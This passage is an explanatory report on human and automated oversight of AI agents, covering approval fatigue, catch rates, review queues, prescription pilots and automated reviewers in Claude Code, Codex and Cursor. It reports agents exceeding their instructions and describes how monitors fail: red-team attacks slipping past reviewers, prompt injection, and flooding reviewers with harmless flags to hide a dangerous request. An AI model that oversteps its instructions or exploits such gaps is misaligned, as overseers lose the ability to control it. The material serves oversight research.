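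The 97% also excludes requests that users never see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so software that infers users' preferences from past approvals could get them wrong.

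Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. The 39% is not a catch rate, since users may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach. But the gap suggests that users can scrutinize the same software much more closely when they review plans instead of single actions. Users know what they wanted and can compare a plan with it, but to judge a command they have to work out what a line of code will do, often in the middle of other work.

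A survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, supports this explanation. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

Among these developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Often approving actions without close review was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People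 who approve freely may run into more problems, so the gap doesn't show that knowing about problems makes people careless.

### Experiments in which approvers caught more

In one part of Yan's experiment, 34 people without a software background answered all 18 requests that an agent made during a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven requests went beyond the task. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a mild case that accounts for many of the misses. Participants blocked 68% of the other six requests that went beyond the task.

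These participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The session was short and the requests were in plain language. Because more than a third of the requests were out of bounds, participants were also reminded to be suspicious far more often than someone who sees one bad request in a thousand.

Approvers can also fail when they are trying hard. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%).

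Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they tested something relevant to the task in only 40. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognised it in 30. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

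Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 79% of the solutions in which they had failed to fix the defect. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

| Experiment | What approvers had to catch | How common it was | Caught | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
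| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | Two of six tasks | 39% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | An action that broke the user's instructions | Six of 12 requests | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | An action outside the task | Seven of 18 requests | 60% | 6% |

The tasks differ too much to rank strictly, but approvers did worst where bad requests were rarest. Bad requests are probably even rarer in ordinary use.

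### Automation bias and its opposite

Approvers may also trust the machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Refusing an approval prompt also takes extra effort, because the approver has to work out what to do instead, while approving takes one click. A review cited in the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* found that wrong advice from a machine increased wrong decisions by about a quarter.

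People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants gave their own answer to an identification task and then saw advice from an AI system. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

These findings are compatible because the people in the last experiment had already formed a view they could defend, whereas someone who approves an agent's command usually has no answer of their own to compare it with. Warning approvers to distrust the machine could lead them to approve fewer bad actions but block more good ones.

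### What radiologists add

The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from hospitals. In a study of more than 32,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, radiologists disagreed with an AI tool in about 2% of cases, or roughly 640. Expert radiologists examined these disagreements and found that the original radiologist was right in 88.7% of them, or about 570, the trade publication Respiratory Therapy reported. According to the World Economic Forum article, the value of the human lay in catching the rare, hard case.

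The 88.7% is the share of the radiologists' overrides that were right, not the share of the tool's errors that they caught. The experts settled only disagreements, so a clot that both the tool and the radiologist missed would not appear in these figures. Anthropic's 13.6%, by contrast, measures how often a bad action led to an override. By the radiologists' measure, Anthropic's testers were right every time they blocked a planted command.

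The radiologists also had a different job from someone approving an agent's actions. The tool flagged suspicious scans to help them decide which to read first, but they read the scans themselves, using years of training and the same images the tool had. To do the equivalent, an approver would work out independently what the agent should do next.

A second opinion helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a 2026 study at three centres, found that the AI alone made 43 errors, including 36 false alarms. Radiologists alone made 29 errors, including 17 missed clots. Together they made seven. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the person caught almost nothing that the software had missed.

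Radiologists may come to rely more on the software over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. During the study, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. They may have learned that the tool was more reliable than they had thought, or they may have begun to defer to it as their workload grew. The rejection rate, like the 97% approval rate, is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

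### When a person adds something

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that pattern holds here, a person should add little to an automated reviewer that catches six times as many dangerous commands as the person does.

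A 2026 reanalysis of the same research, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people whether their decisions had been right. Explanations from the AI were linked to better results when people also got this feedback, and to worse results when they did not. The reanalysis compared existing studies, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Still, the pattern suggests a problem for approval gates, because someone who approves a command that secretly leaks a password may never find out.

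People are therefore most likely to improve a decision when they know facts that the software does not, can check its work independently, and later learn whether they were right. The head of fraud risk who knows about a new contract with a travel agency meets the first condition, while a programmer clicking through routine commands may meet none.

None of these experiments tested executives deciding whether to release a model. Executives have days to decide and few decisions to make, so approval fatigue should affect them less. But Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that time is not enough if the approver doesn't know what to test.

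### How overseeing agents could erode skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a reason to expect approvers to get worse over the years as well as over a session. It describes industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators stepped in when something went wrong. By then the operators might be out of practice, yet they needed more skill than usual because the plant was behaving abnormally. Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which the next generation would never learn.

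Watching for rare faults is hard even for skilled people. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because approvers keep up their judgment and their knowledge of the task by doing the work that agents now do for them. This could get worse if developers train agents to win approval, because tired approvers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later agents will produce more of them.

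Direct evidence of lost skill is limited and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found only one study that measured lost skill directly in medicine. In that study, 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool that points out growths. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these unassisted procedures before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% after. The study compared only three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

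A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used a similar tool. Experienced doctors found at least one sizeable growth in 28.3% of procedures before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results don't rule out a small loss, but it is probably not as large as the one in Poland, although the two studies counted growths differently.

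Doctors in both countries still did every examination by hand. Someone who approves an agent's work may stop doing that work altogether, so their skills could fade faster, though neither study tested this.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that users only read search results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is unfolding, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Wu and colleagues cite usage data that partly support the objection: experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often.
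- **Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but reply that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no screen can cure the fatigue of a long session. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports them. A new screen that listed an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.
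- **Safer AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training AI on people's preferences depends on the same human judgment that they expect to weaken.

Anthropic's experiment raises a different objection, that another program may check actions better than a person. Mitchell and colleagues would use automatic checks to supplement human review, not replace it. Their argument about fading skill does not settle whether a person or a program is the better checker, because a person whose skills have faded may still know what the user wanted, while a program has to infer it.

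### Remedies for inattention

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies but do not test them. One is to plant known errors in an agent's work and give approvers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure inattention, but not that they reduce it.

Dissanayake and colleagues come closer to testing that. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though practice may explain some of the improvement. More of the participants' checks were relevant, but they did not check more often.

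The effect of seeing a single failure may be short-lived. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If it holds up, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep people alert. But Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Approvers might also come to assume that a real dangerous request is another test.

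Rotating approvers or giving them breaks would address fatigue. But even if fatigue caused the whole decline in Anthropic's experiment, restoring everyone to their early performance would mean catching only about 17% of dangerous commands.

Better evidence supports asking people to record their own view before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. Recording a view first is impractical for routine commands, because the approver would have to guess each command in advance. It suits a model release much better, because executives could write down, before seeing any test results, which ones would make them refuse.

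Organisations could also track how long reviews take. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though they were almost equally confident in both cases. A sudden drop in review time could be a useful warning. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that measures lose their value once they become targets. For example, an approver who knows that reviews are timed can leave the request open and do something else.

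Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skill by letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. No experiment described here tests whether this helps people oversee agents, but the difference between advanced programmers and beginners gives some reason to try it.

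## Choosing which decisions go to a person

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each asks for approval ten times an hour. A reviewer who spends one minute on each request can answer 60 an hour, so the company needs about 167 reviewers working without pause at any given time. If each reviewer works 40 hours a week, it would have to employ about 700 to cover every hour of the day and night. Most companies would rather send people fewer decisions, so they have to choose which ones can safely go without human review.

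### Why reviewers need spare time

Requests start to pile up well before a reviewer is fully busy. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a request to its answer, in hours, is:

1 / (60 − arrivals)

Here 60 is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour, and "arrivals" is the number that come in. At 50 requests an hour, the average is 6 minutes. At 57 it is 20 minutes, and at 59 it is an hour, although the reviewer still spends only a minute on each request. At 60 or more the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing.

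In the model, one reviewer answers requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive independently and at random, and review times vary randomly around an average of one minute. Nobody gives up waiting, and the reviewer never tires or rushes. Real agents often send requests in bursts, which makes the waits longer.

In the earlier model of containing an attack, the harm from delay depends on this total time. A hospital that measures only how long its analyst spends reading an alert could record a delay of one minute when the real delay is 20.

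If all 167 reviewers take requests from a single queue, the average is about four minutes under the same assumptions. If the company instead assigns each reviewer a fixed group of agents, the long-run average is more than eight hours, because one reviewer can fall behind while another has nothing to do.

### A backlog of software flaws

The search for security flaws has already produced a backlog like this. Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and which volunteers often maintain. People then have to decide whether each finding is real and worth fixing. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for 2 November:

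| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Anthropic or a firm reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged it | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so the maintainers have to review those reports themselves.

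The number of fixes is in dispute. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. By either count, maintainers had fixed at most about one in eight of the reported flaws.

The backlog is also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to the ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed, while the number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck is a critic of the project, and Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so its count of fixes may be out of date. Still, delays seem to add duplicates, because the longer a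 finding sits in the queue, the more likely someone else is to report the same flaw.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick once the flaw is confirmed. Better reports take longer to assess, because a nonsensical one is easy to dismiss. Poireault writes that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic's project and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those 34 were not vulnerabilities, and six were confirmed as low severity. At one working day per report, assessing all 45 would take nine weeks.

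One approach is to check findings before asking a maintainer to review them. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saves maintainers time, but if the filter wrongly discards a serious flaw, they won't know it exists.

### Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus

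Many experts now accept that people cannot approve everything agents do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. They make this point under Principle 10, on human oversight, in their report on managing the risks of agents. The report is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

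One recommended approach is for people to make decisions at defined points, which organisations choose according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations can combine prior approval with live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. They can also relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". When one agent passes work to others, whoever runs the overall system should keep oversight consistent across all of them.

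The principle doesn't specify how many actions may skip review or how much evidence of reliability is enough, so each organisation has to decide. Each way of reducing the number of decisions people review misses different errors.

### Sorting by impact or uncertainty

The most common method is to sort actions into tiers by impact and reversibility, as the six cyber agencies do in their joint guidance. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

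Tiers can give reviewers enough time to do their job properly. If the company with 1,000 agents sends only 1% of requests to people, reviewers receive 100 an hour. Nine reviewers could spend five minutes on each, although the company would need a few more to keep the queue short. The other 9,900 actions each hour go ahead without human review. If one in 10,000 of those is dangerous, about 24 dangerous actions go through every day.

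Someone also has to put each action in the right tier. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files. In simulations of rules that each banned one kind of action, the system missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. The model read only general descriptions of the tools, so it could not tell harmless uses of a tool from dangerous ones. Sorting each request separately would help with this problem, but not with a series of low-tier actions that together do serious harm, like the ten $900 payments.

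Another method is to refer an action to a person when the software is uncertain. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to reviewers. This works if the software tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. In Yan's test, sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share of banned tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but increased unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model had made them with high confidence.

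Attackers can also exploit the referral of decisions to people. Bengio and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind, where researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Someone who can get the software to flag hundreds of harmless actions as uncertain can fill the reviewers' queue and hide a dangerous request in it.

### Samples and batches

Random sampling doesn't depend on the software knowing which cases are difficult. If a share *f* of the cases are bad and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad case is:

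1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of cases are bad, checking 14 gives about an even chance of finding at least one, checking 45 gives a 90% chance, and checking 90 gives a 99% chance. These figures assume that cases are independent and that the reviewer recognises every bad one. Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters. If one case in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer has to check about 2,300 for a 90% chance of finding one.

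Sampling also usually happens after the action. A bank that checks a sample of its AI-written letters can discover that the software misstates people's debts and fix the software, but most customers who received a wrong letter will not be in the sample. Sampling therefore suits frequent errors that are easy to correct. An organisation can check more of the cases that look risky, but it should keep part of the sample random so that it knows how often the cases that look safe go wrong.

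In batch review, a person looks at many similar requests together. This reduces interruptions and can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single requests. For example, a finance manager who sees ten payments to one new supplier on the same page is more likely to notice the total.

Batching delays requests and encourages hasty review. If a reviewer receives a batch every hour, a request waits 30 minutes on average before anyone sees it. If the reviewer can only accept or reject a whole batch of 50 deletions, stopping one bad deletion means blocking 49 good ones. Even when reviewers can decide on each item separately, they will be tempted to approve them all at once. Batches work best when requests can wait and the screen shows unusual items first.

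### Rules that users write

Users can also make decisions in advance by writing standing rules. Yan tested this in August 2026 by comparing the 34 people who answered all 18 of an agent's requests with two other groups. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day, in which seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's tasks.

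For the second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

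| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Out-of-task actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of out-of-task actions. After adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the AI model, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over such a short day.

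The main problem was that most rules postponed the decision until the agent asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. All the requests for private information during the day went beyond the user's tasks, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering those tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They could not have known in advance that none of the requests would be needed, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

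It isn't clear why this group approved so many of the requests. This may be partly because people who wrote "never" rules did not see those requests at all, which left the more permissive people to answer them. Some participants may also have relaxed because they had already set rules. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations. Participants also had no money or data of their own at stake.

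Referral helps only if the person then makes the right decision. The AI model referred every action it should have, but people in the group with the model still approved almost half of them.

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one regular correspondent but asking the user about new ones. For reversible actions, the software could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Before users choose an "ask" rule, the software could also show them how many prompts it is likely to produce.

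### Testing whether people understand what they approved

In AI research, people may approve work that they no longer understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper also examines proposed code changes in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

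People formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that contributors submitted without detectable AI use, the same share as before. A company that tracked only whether a review took place would have missed the drop in comments. That drop is a good reason to check whether reviewers understand less, though it doesn't prove that they do, because the code may have improved or software may have caught the simple mistakes first.

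Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that AI companies test people's understanding directly. An audit would work as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review.
2. The auditors study the work before they tell the people responsible, who then get too little notice to learn it from scratch.
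3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. For each important question, at least one member of the team must have an adequate answer.
5. After a fail, the company pauses the release or internal use of any system that depends on the work until the team has corrected the problem. Repeated failures can cost a unit its authority to release anything.

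Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers generally cannot yet. The company may not punish individuals for a poor result, a rule meant to discourage cheating and scapegoating.

The proposal uses random audits to check whether teams understand their work, instead of checking the output. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits, so auditors with a small budget would have to rely on warning signs.

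No company has tried these audits, and the proposal has two weaknesses. First, the auditors may depend on the company for income or access, which Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge and would address through outside oversight of the auditors. Second, the audits would test only whether approvers know enough to make a decision. A researcher could explain a training method perfectly and still have missed the line of code that breaks it, so measuring how often approvers decide correctly would still require planted errors.

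### Utah's prescription pilots

Graduated autonomy starts with approval of every action and loosens the requirement as the system builds up a good record. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect.
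2. From there to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Physicians therefore stop approving prescriptions in advance after 100 patients. A physician who finds a mistake in the second stage can correct it, but the patient may already have used the wrong cream. In the third stage, physicians never see most patients' prescriptions. The risk is limited because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin.

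Utah used a similar design in an earlier pilot, in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random. Counting each class separately makes sense because a system that handles one kind of drug well may handle another badly. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

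### What a clean record proves

Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 acne prescriptions. If the system's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^100. At an error rate of 3%, that chance is just under 5%. It is even lower at higher rates, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the bound falls to about 0.6%. Among 10,000 patients, those rates would mean 300 and 60 wrong prescriptions.

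These bounds assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches only some, the bound on the true error rate is the usual one divided by the catch rate. The last column below uses 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's test of its coding agent:

| Cases with no error found | Upper bound if the reviewer catches every error | Upper bound if the reviewer catches 13.6% |
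|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 22% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 4.4% |

That figure is only an illustration. A physician who reads one patient's prescription is doing a familiar task and should catch far more errors than a tester clicking through commands. But the example shows how much a clean record depends on the reviewer's ability to catch mistakes. If the system made a mistake with one patient in ten, a perfect reviewer would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of finding no mistakes in 100 cases. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of mistakes would have about a 1 in 4 chance.

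Careless approval can lead an organisation to supervise a system less. If a tired reviewer approves everything, the record shows no errors and the organisation relaxes its checks. The same system would stay under supervision if a more careful reviewer found its errors.

An organisation can reduce the problem by measuring the reviewer as well as the system. A clinic, for example, could add 20 wrong prescriptions to the physician's queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a pharmacy. If the physician caught 18, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 90%, and the bound after 100 clean cases would rise only from 3% to about 3.3%. With only 20 test cases, the true catch rate could be well below 90%. A second physician could also review some cases without seeing the first one's answer, and the clinic could ask patients later whether the treatment had harmed them.

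Even a well-checked record applies only to similar cases and the same system. The first 100 patients might be young and healthy, while later ones take other medicines that the system overlooks. An update to the model could also introduce new errors. The system's permission to act alone should lapse, at least in part, when the patients or the software change significantly, and physicians should resume approving prescriptions in advance until the new version has its own record.

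## Automated reviewers and preset limits

A company with 1,000 agents and too few human reviewers can check actions in two other ways before they take effect. A second AI model can approve or block each action, or people can set limits in advance for software to enforce. Claude Code now uses the first method by default, and American stockbrokers have had to use the second since 2011.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

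Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent decides to delete some old branches, which are separate versions of the code. In auto mode, an automated reviewer usually takes the place of the approval prompt. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order of the checks:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, much as in manual mode, so some commands still bring up a prompt.
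2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including the command to delete the branches.
4. If the reviewer blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach.

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have written them. But without this information, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

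The reviewer can approve many destructive actions if the user asked for exactly that action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite a branch's history on a shared server, but "clean up the repo" does not. The reviewer can never approve sending the user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

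After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the programmer gets approval prompts again. This catches an agent that keeps attempting actions the reviewer recognises as dangerous, but not one whose harmful actions pass review. Anthropic originally ended unattended runs at these limits because nobody was there to answer prompts. According to its current documentation, the software now only blocks the action and the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to mistaken blocks, but it also gives an agent that has gone wrong more chances to get a harmful action past the reviewer.

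### Outside tests and flagged sessions

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the automated reviewer would miss. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

These figures include attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic, so the attacks Apollo kept secret are a fairer test. On those, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would normally do, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

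Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no figures but raises the question of when an automated reviewer should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop some work that would never have done harm, while waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to prevent damage.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions in material the agents read could take control of them. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds. The effect of OpenAI's equivalent was clearer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without a reviewer and 5.8% with one, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time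 Anthropic published these results.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison could mislead because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurred in 63 of each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

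Users also chose their own mode, and at least one keeps manual approval for the most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, who switches out of auto mode and verifies each step by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman said. Anthropic found the same gap at every severity level it examined, but that doesn't solve either problem, whereas assigning users to the two modes at random would.

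### False blocks and OpenAI's reviewer

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding whether to block it. When Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the safe actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

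The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share the reviewer missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true second-stage miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

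Even a low rate of false blocks can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose ten in every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. At the published rates, the reviewer would block about eight of those, along with 40 safe actions, so five out of six blocks would be wrong. This is tolerable because the agent usually has to try only once more after a false block, but it would be much less tolerable if each one woke an engineer.

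In OpenAI's Codex, an automated reviewer checks only requests to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

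Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's is given the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, though not its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer can also look up missing facts. It could therefore check where the job number 123 came from, but it is more exposed to misleading text. The coding tool Cursor also lets its reviewer inspect files, such as a script that a command would run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in this Cursor mode interrupt the user at least once.

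| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked | 0.4% of safe actions | 0.9% of reviewed actions, safe or dangerous | About 4% of reviewed actions, safe or dangerous |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases of agents overstepping | Not reported |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts the user after three in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current task after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews | Not reported |

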